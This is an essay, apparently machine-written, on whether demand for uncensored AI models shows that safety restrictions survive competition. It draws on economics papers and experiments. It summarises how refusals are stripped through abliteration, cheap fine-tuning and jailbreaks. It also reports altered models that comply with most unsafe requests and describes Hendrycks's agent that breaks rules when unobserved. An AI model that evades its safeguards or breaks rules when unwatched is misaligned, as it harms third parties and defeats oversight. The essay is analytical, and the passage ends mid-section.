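# Demand for less restricted AI models as a test of whether constraints survive competition

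## Restricted and less restricted models, and what a market test would show

Companies that sell AI models limit what those models will do. A restriction, or constraint, is any limit that a developer builds into a model or writes into its terms of use. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to make a bomb, and an agent (a model that carries out tasks for its user, such as writing and running code) may decline to break into a computer. Users mostly notice restrictions through these refusals.

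Some users want AI models with fewer constraints. They download altered models that rarely refuse, pay companies that advertise fewer limits, or look for wording that gets a restricted model to break its rules. Their behaviour bears on whether developers can keep constraints on AI agents while competing for customers. If buyers prefer products without constraints, and competition rewards what buyers prefer, then a careful developer could lose customers to a careless one. Demand for less restricted models is one of the few ways to check both assumptions against what people do.

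### How restrictions get into a product

Most restrictions start in training. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on requests paired with the replies they want, including refusals. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies and a second model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developer then adjusts the chat model until its replies score well. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, describes this sequence and cites research suggesting that the resulting safety behaviour can be shallow, sometimes affecting only the first few words of a reply.

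Training of this kind is also imprecise. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), NPR reporter Huo Jingnan describes both errors: harmful requests that get through, and users who complain that a model refused something innocuous. Refusing a request that the developer's own policy would allow is called over-refusal.

Developers can also put filters around the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced a model released in two versions, describes one such system. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model answers instead, and the user is notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it happened to most requests about biology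 and chemistry. Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the filters cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests, and said it meant to narrow them.

Terms of use are the remaining layer. They forbid things the model may be able to do, so they depend on enforcement, and a developer can turn a written rule into a filter. According to a passage from Anthropic's *System Card* for the same release, quoted by a reader on the forum Hacker News, building competing models with Claude already broke the company's terms, and new safeguards would now make Claude less effective at requests about developing frontier models. Unlike the other filters, these would not notify the user.

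The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls the stacking of safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring "defence-in-depth". Where each safeguard operates matters for a market test. Training changes the weights, the model's numerical parameters, so every copy carries its effects. Filters run on the developer's servers, and the developer can enforce terms of use mainly where it can monitor and close accounts. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, therefore reaches users with little besides its training to restrict it, and the developer cannot see what they ask.

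### Three ways round them

An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered after release so that it refuses far fewer requests. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. People mostly fine-tune models for particular jobs, but the kind of training that taught a model to refuse can also teach it to stop refusing. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of altered models on the hosting site Hugging Face, cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a large open model for under $200.

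The other common way is abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the internal signal behind refusals. It grew out of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which showed that blocking one pattern of internal activity made chat models answer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusal is more complicated, with distinct signals for different kinds of refusal as well as a shared core.

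Both techniques now require little of the user. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that abliteration used to require a senior data scientist and now takes an internet connection and a $400 laptop. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open-weight models with their predecessors and found that the newer ones were not reliably more resistant.

People who don't want to run a model themselves can pay someone else to do it. Featherless, which hosts open-weight models for subscribers, recommends one on its page *Best Uncensored AI Models 2026* for security research and other technical work "where hedging wastes your time". A company can also train its own model to follow looser rules and make that the selling point.

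A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a restricted model do what it would normally refuse, for instance by presenting the request as a poem or role-play, and it requires no change to the model itself. Most jailbreaks work only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic reserves the term "universal jailbreak" for one that lets a user use a model as if it had no safeguards. It reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on its filters without finding any, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. A developer can patch a jailbreak once it learns of it, but it cannot recall an uncensored model that people have already downloaded.

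Some people who take these routes have legitimate reasons. WYSU's report mentions pornography, an extremist asking about explosives and a would-be phone scammer, but also security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the abliteration tools, objects on principle to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable.

Users' motives matter less to competition than whom they pay. Someone who jailbreaks a subscription chatbot still pays the restricted seller, and someone who downloads an uncensored model usually pays nobody for it. The economic argument depends on revenue, and only customers of permissive sellers move revenue from restricted companies to permissive ones.

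### Selection without intention

The modern form of the idea that markets select goes back to Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Textbooks of the time assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian objected that under uncertainty "maximise profit" is not a usable instruction, because every action has a range of possible outcomes, the ranges overlap, and nobody can say beforehand which action will earn the most. So he dropped the assumption and looked at results. Firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, regardless of whether the survivors were clever or lucky.

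He imagines a crowd of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic will move too.

Milton Friedman took the argument further in 1953. According to Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), he held that natural selection among firms helps to justify treating them as if they maximised profit, because the behaviour that comes closest to maximising profit lasts, whether or not firms intend it.

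Applied to AI, the argument implies that a restriction's survival depends on whether it leaves the developer better or worse off than its rivals. It doesn't matter whether the developer restricted the model out of conviction, fear of lawsuits or habit.

Competition rewards sellers for doing better than their rivals. Alchian compares business to a race in which the prize goes to the fastest runner even if everyone is loafing. If every seller refuses the same requests, refusing puts none of them at a disadvantage, however much users resent the refusals. Blume and Easley add that selection can only work on behaviour that already exists in the market. A test therefore needs a less restricted rival that is available to ordinary buyers.

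Losses also have to harm the firm, and economists have proposed two ways they might: the firm uses up its retained earnings, or investors stop giving it capital. A developer with patient investors could carry a costly restriction for years. Even where losses do harm firms, the outcome is less tidy than Friedman hoped. Blume and Easley showed in earlier work that prices shift as capital moves between firms, which changes their relative profitability, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Permissiveness might be very profitable while few companies offer it and stop being profitable once many do.

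### Why this demand looks like a test

Demand for a single feature can rarely be observed on its own, because competing products usually differ in several ways. Two cars with different safety records, for example, may also differ in engine, price and dealer. But an open-weight model and its abliterated copy can be the same size and free on the same website, and the intended difference between them is how often they refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that 20 altered models complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models.

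The match isn't perfect, because the edit can damage the model. Young found that abliteration changed scores on school arithmetic problems by anything from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of almost 19, depending on the model and the tool. Two of the tools lowered scores by less than 0.3 points on average across three models. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at West Point, also warns of measurable degradation and calls the results uncertain for the largest models. So a user may stay with the original because the altered copy performs worse, not because they like the refusals. If anything, comparing counts of originals and altered copies understates the appeal of fewer refusals alone.

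A comparison between an uncensored model and the best commercial products is even looser. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, and someone who leaves a leading chatbot for an uncensored model also gives up that lead in capability.

The most closely matched pair of models comes from a single company. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model at the same price, and Fable carries strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos through a verification programme, so the number of Mythos users reflects whom the company admits. Because the price is the same, there is also no premium to observe. The pair shows that a seller can separate restrictions from capability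 almost completely, but not what buyers would do if they could choose freely between the two.

### What a test has to measure

A useful test would measure the level of demand for less restricted models, how that demand changes over time, what users will pay, whether they keep using the models, and whether sellers of restricted models loosen their own products in response.

The current level of permissive use is the easiest measure to find, but also the easiest to misread. If permissive products have held 3% of all use for years, they occupy a niche that restricted sellers can live beside indefinitely. If they have risen to 3% from 1% a year ago, they may be in the early part of a takeover. The level can also be low because laws or hosting sites keep permissive products out of reach, in which case it measures supply rather than demand. It also depends heavily on where one looks. *Uncensored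 AI in the Wild* drew on 8,608 Hugging Face repositories that its keyword search had flagged as probably altered, yet its October 2025 check of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosted models, found one uncensored model out of 529.

Willingness to pay matters because profits determine which models survive. A modest number of subscribers who pay extra for fewer refusals could finance a better permissive model, while a million free downloads add nothing to anyone's retained earnings. Retention matters too, because it helps distinguish preference from curiosity. Someone who uses an uncensored model once to get a forbidden answer and then returns to a mainstream chatbot costs the chatbot's seller very little.

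The response of restricted sellers may be the most informative of the five, since restrictions could disappear without any restricted company failing if those companies copied their permissive rivals. The test has to distinguish a developer that gives up a restriction by answering requests its policy used to forbid from one that keeps its policy and corrects an over-refusal, for example by narrowing a filter so that harmless chemistry questions get through.

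The success of one permissive company, or one strict one, is weak evidence unless we know how many others started out the same way, because a company can prosper by luck. Alchian illustrated this with a calculation borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until the player who lost the first toss has drawn level. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years.

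There are three views of what demand for less restricted models shows. The first is that competition removes restrictions, because buyers move to the models that refuse least and sellers either loosen their own models or lose business. The second is that restrictions survive, because most buyers rarely encounter them and some value what they protect. The third is that this demand tests something else, because a person who wants a chatbot to write anything doesn't necessarily want an agent that will deceive other people.

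## The case that competition removes restrictions

The argument that competition will remove restrictions starts from the fact that users choose the model, while many restrictions exist to protect other people. When a chatbot refuses to write a script for a phone scam, the refusal protects the people the scammer would have called, who have no say in which chatbot the scammer uses. A user who cares only about the task ignores harm to third parties and sees the refusal as a defect.

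Removing the restrictions from some models takes little effort. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the abliteration tool Heretic, said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Outsiders can't easily do this to Claude or ChatGPT because they don't have access to the weights. But the same article notes that open models have historically narrowed the gap with the leading closed ones within six to 12 months, so a closed developer's technical lead protects its restrictions only temporarily.

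Switching is easy too. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can put the same question to another one in a different browser tab.

If all this holds, every refusal sends some business to a rival. The restricted seller can loosen its model or accept a smaller share of the market, and if it loosens, the remaining strict sellers look worse by comparison. This can happen without anyone wanting unsafe AI, because a developer can believe in its restrictions and still lose too much revenue to keep them.

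### When scruples cost money

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains how competition can lead sellers with scruples to abandon them, without any special greed on their part. He treats ethical conduct as a normal good, something people buy more of as their income rises. A factory owner who dislikes child labour pays for that preference by hiring adults at higher wages. When a competitor hires children and cuts its prices, the owner's income falls, and so does the amount the owner will spend on principle. Eventually the owner hires children as well or goes out of business.

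Shleifer's account of bribery fits AI surprisingly well. Some officials take a bribe to waive part of a firm's taxes. This lowers the firm's costs, which puts pressure on its competitors to bribe too, and neither party has any reason to go to the police. By contrast, a firm that has to bribe an official for a permit it was already entitled to loses money and has every reason to complain. A permissive answer to a harmful request resembles the tax bribe because the user is satisfied, the seller keeps a customer, and the eventual victim doesn't know the conversation took place. An over-refusal annoys the customer, who may well complain. A developer that listens only to complaints will therefore hear mostly about the refusals it should drop.

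Loosening a model's restrictions mainly brings in revenue, whereas most of Shleifer's examples involve cutting costs. His exception is American universities, which took up commercial sport, research and online teaching because they needed money to compete for staff and students. Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, regretted the trend but recognised that competition drove it.

Shleifer doubts that consumers will solve the problem, since most shoppers want cheaper shoes now and don't care who makes them. Moral pressure works better on firms that earn rents, meaning profits beyond what they need to stay in business. Nike earns rents from its brand, so protesters can get it to refuse child labour, but an unknown subcontractor with thin margins can't afford to. By the same logic, restrictions on AI should last longest at developers with a strong brand or a clear technical lead, and disappear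 first among companies that host the same open-weight models as their competitors.

Shleifer himself concludes that competition does not destroy ethical behavior, at least in the long run. He argues that competition makes societies richer, and that richer people will pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through government enforcement. Their idea of what is ethical also tends to improve. So the paper supports the claim that competition puts pressure on restrictions, but not the claim that it removes them for good. Even the short-run mechanism is disputed. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) argued in *The Morality of Markets* that intense competition need not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about consequences.

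He also warns that conduct people condemn is sometimes harmless or useful. Similarly, some refusals block harmless or useful requests. If competition removed only these over-refusals, nobody would lose any protection.

### Selection among agents

Shleifer's sellers decide to give up their scruples, but *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a process that needs no such decision and applies it to AI agents. Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents goals and rules such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes the rule to "don't get caught breaking the law". He expects this company's agent to generally do better, because it has all the stricter agent's options and more. It may seldom break the law, but it gains whenever doing so would help it and nobody would notice.

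The reasoning has a simple mathematical form. Let A be the set of actions open to the strict agent, B the larger set open to the loose one, and V(x) the payoff from action x. Because B contains everything in A,

max V(x) over B ≥ max V(x) over A.

A less restricted agent is sure to do at least as well as a more restricted one only if each action brings the same return whichever agent takes it. If other people can tell the two apart, they may offer better terms to the one they know won't cheat them, and the other can then lose more from having extra options than it gains from using them. Hendrycks accepts that even selfish agents cooperate when both sides gain or when they expect punishment, but he thinks neither reason would give advanced AI systems much incentive to cooperate with humans.

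His example concerns a conduct restriction, a limit on how an agent may treat other parties while acting for its user. Most chatbot refusals enforce content restrictions, which limit what a model will write, draw or explain. The argument about extra options is stronger for conduct restrictions, because breaking one can win a contract or avoid a fine, while many users never ask for content that the rules forbid.

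Hendrycks argues that Darwinian reasoning applies to software, using conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: the members of a population differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI models meet these conditions without biological reproduction because companies adapt old models and imitate successful ones. His example is the web browser. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to avoid, but users still left for Chrome. Microsoft stayed in the business with a later browser, Edge, that runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. A restricted AI developer could likewise survive by copying less restricted competitors and dropping its own restrictions.

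Hendrycks also argues that competition has been eroding safety for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to neural networks, which learn for themselves and are far more capable but much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up a safety property for a large gain in performance. It is weaker evidence that they will give up refusals, because removing refusals doesn't make a model more intelligent. Over the same period, developers also began training chatbots to refuse some requests. ChatGPT had refusals from the start, though users found ways around them within days.

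Hendrycks argues that competition shapes AI models much as natural selection would, even though people decide which models to build, because developers under competition mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. In his view, anyone who thinks selection will be weak has to argue that models will adapt slowly, that there will be few different ones, and that competition between them will be mild. These claims are reasonable to check, and the results could differ between hosted open-weight models and the few most capable closed ones.

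### Those who fear the outcome and those who welcome it

Hendrycks fears this outcome. He wants regulation, cooperation between developers, and agents with an "artificial conscience" that blocks immoral actions. He also criticises people who welcome AI systems as humanity's successors, and he counts the computer scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton among them.

The people who make uncensored models mostly want users to control the machine. In the NPR report that WYSU carried, Weidmann compared AI to a search engine and said that criminal use followed from AI models being tools. He objected to a few companies setting the rules, saying this created a "stifling intellectual climate". He also argued that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, existing power structures would become permanent. Anthropic offers Mythos to approved organisations and the more heavily safeguarded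 Fable to everyone else, which gives that worry some substance, whatever one thinks of the company's reasons. Weidmann was working to keep Heretic available in case sites such as Hugging Face took abliterated models down.

Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer who makes the Dolphin models, gave a fuller defence in *Uncensored Models*. He objects that many open models learned their refusals from ChatGPT's answers and so inherited American popular culture and a progressive political slant. He thinks Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans should each be able to have their own model. He also points out that refusals obstruct legitimate work, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, and he appeals to ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want."

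His remaining, more technical reason is that anyone who wants to build their own restrictions into a model needs one without someone else's. This makes download counts harder to interpret, because a person who downloads an uncensored model may intend to restrict it again in a different way.

Hartford calls it unarguably good for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and he concedes that restrictions give the company behind a chatbot legal, political and public-relations protection. He later published a rebuttal that he had asked GPT-4 to write, which began with the risk of misuse. In *GPT-4's Rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he granted that both sides had some validity but maintained that his own argument was stronger.

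Neither man's case depends on uncensored models being profitable. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reported that the venture capital firm had given Hartford a grant, with no claim to future equity, so that he could work without pressure to earn financial returns. Such a grant shows that somebody values the models it funds, but not that they can survive market competition.

### How fast a small share could grow

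Suppose that restricted models get R units of use in a quarter and unrestricted ones get U. The odds of restricted to unrestricted use are R/U. If restricted models lose a fraction s of their relative share each quarter, the odds shrink by a factor of (1 − s) every time, so after t quarters

odds(t) = odds(0) × (1 − s)^t.

Growth in the market as a whole doesn't change the ratio of unrestricted to restricted use, because it raises both in the same proportion. Both kinds of use can therefore rise while restricted models lose share. A rising count of uncensored downloads is weak evidence of such a shift unless the count for restricted models is growing more slowly.

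The two kinds reach parity when the odds equal 1, which happens after

t = ln(odds(0)) ÷ −ln(1 − s)

quarters. Take a market in which restricted models have 99% of use, so that the odds are 99 to 1. With s = 0.05, parity takes about 90 quarters, or more than 22 years. With s = 0.20, it takes about 21 quarters, a little over five years.

| Time elapsed | Unrestricted share, s = 0.05 | Unrestricted share, s = 0.20 |
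|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 year | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 2 years | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| 5 years | 2.7% | 46.7% |
| 10 years | 7.3% | 98.7% |

The slow start follows from the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's frequency changes, which Hendrycks uses to extend Darwinian reasoning beyond biology. If p is the restricted share, then in this simple case the equation gives a change over one quarter of

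Δp = −s × p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − sp).

The product p(1 − p) is tiny when nearly everyone uses the same kind of model. With s = 0.05, restricted models lose about 0.05 percentage points of market share in the first quarter. With the same s and equal shares, they would lose about 1.3 points a quarter, roughly 25 times as much.

So a small unrestricted share today doesn't refute the view that competition removes restrictions. The trend is more informative. If the share rose from 1% to 3% in a year, s would be about 0.24, and at that rate unrestricted models would reach parity in about three more years. If the share stays flat while unrestricted models are easy to get, s is close to zero and they are not displacing restricted ones. If the share falls, s is negative and restricted models are gaining.

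A flat trend is stronger evidence the longer it lasts and the better the measurements are. With s = 0.05, the unrestricted share rises from 1.0% to 1.2% in a year, a change that most surveys of AI use would miss. One flat year could rule out an s of 0.20, but it would take several to rule out 0.05.

### What should happen if the view is right

If competition removes restrictions, the most direct prediction is that less restricted models will gain market share. The people who switch to them should also stay. Companies with more restricted models should copy their permissive rivals, as Microsoft copied a competitor when it adopted Chrome's technology for its own browser. They should not only correct over-refusals but also answer requests that their policies used to forbid, and these changes should come soonest where permissive rivals are strongest.

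Buyers should also pay more for a permissive model than for an equally capable restricted one. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the premise that restrictions are easy to remove. If anyone can strip the refusals from an open-weight model in an afternoon, people are more likely to use unrestricted models, but many sellers will offer them and competition will push the premium towards zero. A lasting premium is plausible only for a seller with something others can't copy, such as a leading closed model. Without a premium, permissive sellers can still win customers, but they will have to make their profits as any other host does, by competing on price and reliability.

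### Where the premises are weak

The formula treats s as a constant, which amounts to assuming that all users want the same thing. Suppose instead that only 5% of use comes from people who care enough about refusals to switch, and that this 5% includes the initial unrestricted 1%. With s = 0.20 inside this group and no movement outside it, the unrestricted share would reach 1.9% after one year and 3.0% after two. The first-year figure would be hard to distinguish from the 2.4% in the table, but after five years the share would be 4.8% instead of 46.7%, and it could never pass 5%. Early growth is therefore much weaker evidence for the view than growth that continues after the keenest users have moved. If the 5% included the heaviest spenders, however, it would be worth much more to a seller than its size suggests.

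The other doubtful premise is that sellers escape the consequences of the harm their models cause. Users may ignore harm to third parties, but courts, journalists and business partners can make the seller bear some of the cost. A company that looks only at profit will loosen a restriction when it expects the extra revenue to exceed its share of that cost. For an anonymous person uploading a model to a hosting site, that share may be close to zero. For a large company with a valuable name and money to sue for, it may exceed anything the company could earn from a model that writes bomb instructions. Hartford makes the same point from the permissive side in the remark about legal and public-relations protection. Even Hendrycks's rule-breaking agent stops breaking rules once the fines exceed the profits. If companies do bear much of the cost, small or anonymous suppliers should become permissive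 while large ones stay restricted, and the market could stay split this way for a long time.

Uncensored models also depend on the developers they are supposed to displace. Weidmann could alter Gemma 4 in 90 minutes because Google had already paid to train it and chosen to release the weights. If competition from altered copies made releasing weights unprofitable, developers could stop, and people who make uncensored models would have only older models to alter. A company that trains a permissive model from scratch avoids this dependence, but it needs enough paying customers to cover the cost of training.

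## The case that restrictions survive competition

A seller loses customers over a restriction only if they run into it and mind. Most people use chatbots for things like emails, homework and code, and a model that won't write a phone scam is as useful to them as one that will. Even Fable's filters, which Anthropic had set cautiously, intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Some buyers want restrictions. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want it explaining how to launder money, and a parent choosing an app for a child may want more refusals than the developer does.

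A developer has to satisfy employees and investors as well as buyers. Researchers with other job offers may avoid a careless company or ask for more pay. Investors may want a higher return if they fear a scandal, and a court may hold the company liable for harm that a restriction would have prevented. A developer that drops its restrictions may therefore lose more money in these ways than it gains from new customers. In that case, competition favours keeping the restrictions, even if nobody at the company believes in them.

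### Why more rivals need not mean fewer scruples

Shleifer argued that competition can push sellers to abandon their scruples. Dewatripont and Tirole modeled the question mathematically and found that, under three conditions, the strength of competition has no effect on how ethically a seller behaves. Their result holds even when customers prefer the less ethical product, as do patients who want a doctor to prescribe opioids too freely and users who resent an AI model's refusals.

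Suppose a restriction makes a subscription worth $1 a month less to each user, and the seller would give up $2 a month per user to prevent the harm the restriction addresses. The seller can keep the restriction and cut its price by $1. Users are then as well off as they would be without the restriction, so none of them leave, and the seller has paid $1 for something it values at $2. The number of rivals doesn't change this, because the discount depends only on how much users dislike the restriction.

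In general, let a be how ethically the seller behaves, W(a) the benefit to other people per unit sold, and α the weight the seller gives that benefit. Let c(a) be the cost of producing a unit and φ(a) the cost to the buyer, in money terms, of the seller's ethics. The seller then chooses a so that

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

The left side of the equation is what slightly better behaviour is worth to the seller, and the right side is what it costs the seller and buyer together. Demand doesn't appear in the equation, so it makes no difference how easily customers can switch. Dewatripont and Tirole attribute this to two effects that cancel out. Stronger competition makes a principled seller lose more customers, but it also lowers the profit on each customer, so the seller has less to gain by giving up the principle.

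The first condition is that sellers care about consequences in proportion to how much they sell. A developer that considers certain outputs wrong in themselves, however rare, may respond to competition by either loosening or tightening its restrictions.

The second is that the cost of behaving better rises in proportion to output. The cost of filtering every request roughly fits this, but training a model to refuse is mostly a one-off cost. If more rivals leave each developer with fewer users, that training costs more per user, and competition can weaken restrictions.

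The argument also requires that prices be free to move. Dewatripont and Tirole mention apps as a case where someone other than the seller may set the price. Free chatbots have a similar problem, since a developer can't offer a discount on a price of zero. When prices are fixed, stronger competition makes sellers less ethical if customers dislike the seller's ethics and more ethical if customers like them. Competition should therefore threaten unpopular restrictions most in free consumer products.

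Even where the conditions hold, the result is only that competition doesn't change the level of ethics. Ponthière and Stevens (2024) point out in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* that this gives no reason to think the level is good. A developer with no scruples would behave just as badly if it had no competitors.

### When the careful seller runs out of money

The strict seller also has to be able to afford the $1 discount. If less scrupulous rivals make $5 a month on each user, a strict seller with the same costs can undercut them by $1 and still make $4. If competition has reduced the rivals' profit to 50 cents, the strict seller would lose 50 cents a month on each user.

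Dewatripont and Tirole make an exception for highly ethical suppliers. When customers prefer the less ethical product and competition is very intense, every seller's standards converge on those of the least ethical one. Non-profits are just as exposed because they have no profits to give up, and a single for-profit entrant can lower standards throughout a market that used to consist entirely of non-profits. Consistent with this, they cite research showing that non-profit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit ones tied managers' pay and dismissals more closely to financial results.

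Ponthière and Stevens think the exception seriously weakens the main result, since real firms have to break even. They find that even in markets where customers value ethics, a firm struggling to break even gives less weight to its own principles.

Even very intense competition removes only the seller's own scruples. Staff who accept lower pay to work for a careful company reduce its costs, as do investors who accept a lower return. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, these savings last however strong competition becomes. The model assumes these preferences and doesn't measure their strength, so it can't show whether AI researchers would really take a pay cut. It does suggest that a restriction is much more likely to survive if customers, staff or investors are paying for it than if it depends on a founder's conscience.

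To pay for careful conduct, customers have to know which sellers are careful. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, changed only this assumption, so that buyers could see only how ethical an industry was on average. If ten firms share a reputation, a firm that behaves better bears the whole cost and gets a tenth of the credit, so more competitors mean less ethical conduct. If customers dislike ethical conduct, more competitors mean more of it, because each firm gets only a fraction of the blame.

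A careful AI developer may take all the blame for its chatbot's refusals but share the credit for preventing rare misuse with careless developers. Users can easily see which chatbot refused them, but not how much work each developer has done to prevent misuse.

### Paying to protect a stranger

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, tested whether people in a market will pay to protect someone outside it. In the Swiss experiment, which an earlier version by Bartling and Weber (2013) describes in detail, each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders. Participants could later exchange their points for money. Sellers could offer a harmful product, which cost nothing to make but took 60 points from a bystander, or a fair one, which cost 10 points to make and harmed nobody. Both were worth 50 points to the buyer.

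In each of 24 rounds, sellers posted prices and buyers chose in random order. If everyone had been selfish, buyers would have bought only the harmful product, at a price close to zero. Instead, 44% of purchases were of the fair product, and that share stayed roughly stable. Buyers paid an average of 2.7 points more for it in the first six rounds and 4.8 more in the last six, so by the end they covered about half of its extra cost.

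Adding two more sellers lowered prices, but the fair product's share rose to 54%. The rise was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that competition helps the fair product, but it is evidence against the idea that more competition quickly drives it out.

Bartling and Weber also ran markets in which buyers could find out which products were harmful only by looking it up. Buyers did so 73% of the time when it was free and 42% when it cost one point. The fair product's share was about 40% in both cases. So many people will support a responsible seller if they can identify one cheaply, but many others won't check.

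The researchers later compared Switzerland with China. According to the Tinbergen Institute's 2014 abstract for a talk by Weber, outside a market, people in the two countries showed similar concern for others, but the harmful product was significantly more common in the Chinese markets. Market behaviour therefore seems to depend on more than how much people care. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one for the paper, from 2019, and records it as successful. The replication also found that it made little difference whether the harm fell on one person or was spread over many. This is relevant to AI because much of the harm from a permissive model would be spread widely.

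The fair product did everything the buyer needed, as a restricted chatbot does for most users. The comparison fails for someone who wants a phone-scam script, because the restricted chatbot is useless for that. So the experiment supports the claim that some ordinary buyers will pay a little for restrictions they never encounter, but it has no bearing on the people those restrictions are meant to stop.

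### The mouse experiment

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech found that people were more willing to let a laboratory mouse die for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. The mice were surplus to research and laboratories would otherwise have killed them, so a refusal saved one. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less. In a second group, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split €20, which they received only if they agreed to let the mouse die, and 72% of sellers were willing to do so for €10 or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, the figure was 76%.

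Falk and Szech ran an experiment in which people decided, alone or by bargaining in pairs, whether mice would die, and concluded that markets erode moral values. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the experiment supported the opposite conclusion. In their view, the people who decided alone were the ones in a normal market, because shoppers usually face a fixed price and decide alone whether to pay it. They also calculated the share of mice that died, which was nearly the same whether people decided alone (45.9%) or bargained in pairs (47.7%).

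Falk and Szech counted people willing to accept a low price, whereas Breyer and Weimann counted deaths. The two counts can differ because a willing seller still needs a willing buyer. For AI, willingness matters to the question of whether markets corrupt people, but actual sales determine which companies survive.

Breyer and Weimann also objected that Falk and Szech had changed several things at once. The people who decided alone made one decision, while the traders played ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020). Their participants could take money for themselves or have the experimenters donate 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for a leprosy patient's operation in India.

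The table shows the share of participants willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less. In the ten-round versions, the researchers used the lowest price each person accepted in any round.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The gap between one round without a market and ten rounds with a market was about 33 percentage points, somewhat wider than the 26 that Falk and Szech found. But when the number of rounds was the same, the market made no significant difference. Repetition explained the gap, perhaps because people who had behaved well in one round felt free to behave worse in another. The researchers cautioned that they had not shown markets to be harmless in general.

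Falk and Szech's market also had no equivalent of the fair product. Nobody could offer a trade that spared the mouse, so the only ethical choice was not to trade. AI companies can sell a restricted model, and for most purposes users lose little by choosing it.

None of these experiments should carry much weight alone. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 experimental designs testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain, so the answer depends heavily on how the researchers set up the market.

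### When dropping a restriction pays

A company that cares only about money can still have good reason to keep a restriction. Let C be its revenue from consumers and B its revenue from businesses. If dropping the restriction would raise consumer revenue by a fraction g, lower business revenue by a fraction l, and bring an expected legal cost of L, the company gains by dropping it when

g·C > l·B + L.

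This assumes that a dollar of revenue is equally profitable from either kind of customer. Staff who leave and investors who demand a higher return would add to the costs on the right-hand side.

A hypothetical company has $100 million in consumer revenue. Dropping a restriction would raise its consumer revenue by 8%, lower its business revenue by 4%, and add no legal costs.

| Business revenue | Consumer gain | Business loss | Net effect | Decision |
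|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $8m | $0 | +$8m | Drop |
| $100m | $8m | $4m | +$4m | Drop |
| $200m | $8m | $8m | $0 | Indifferent |
| $300m | $8m | $12m | −$4m | Keep |

Consumers want the same thing in every row, but the company keeps the restriction only when its business revenue is more than twice its consumer revenue. A legal cost would lower that threshold. With L at $5 million, the company with $100 million in business revenue would also keep the restriction, because dropping it would gain $8 million and lose $9 million.

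The weakest assumption is that business customers would leave. A company could sell a permissive chatbot to consumers and a strict one to businesses, much as Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards. Business customers would then leave only if they objected to the company's reputation. If l fell from 4% to 1% as a result, even the company with $300 million in business revenue would gain by dropping the restriction, since it would lose only $3 million. Some businesses, such as security firms, may want fewer refusals.

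### Why the market could stay divided

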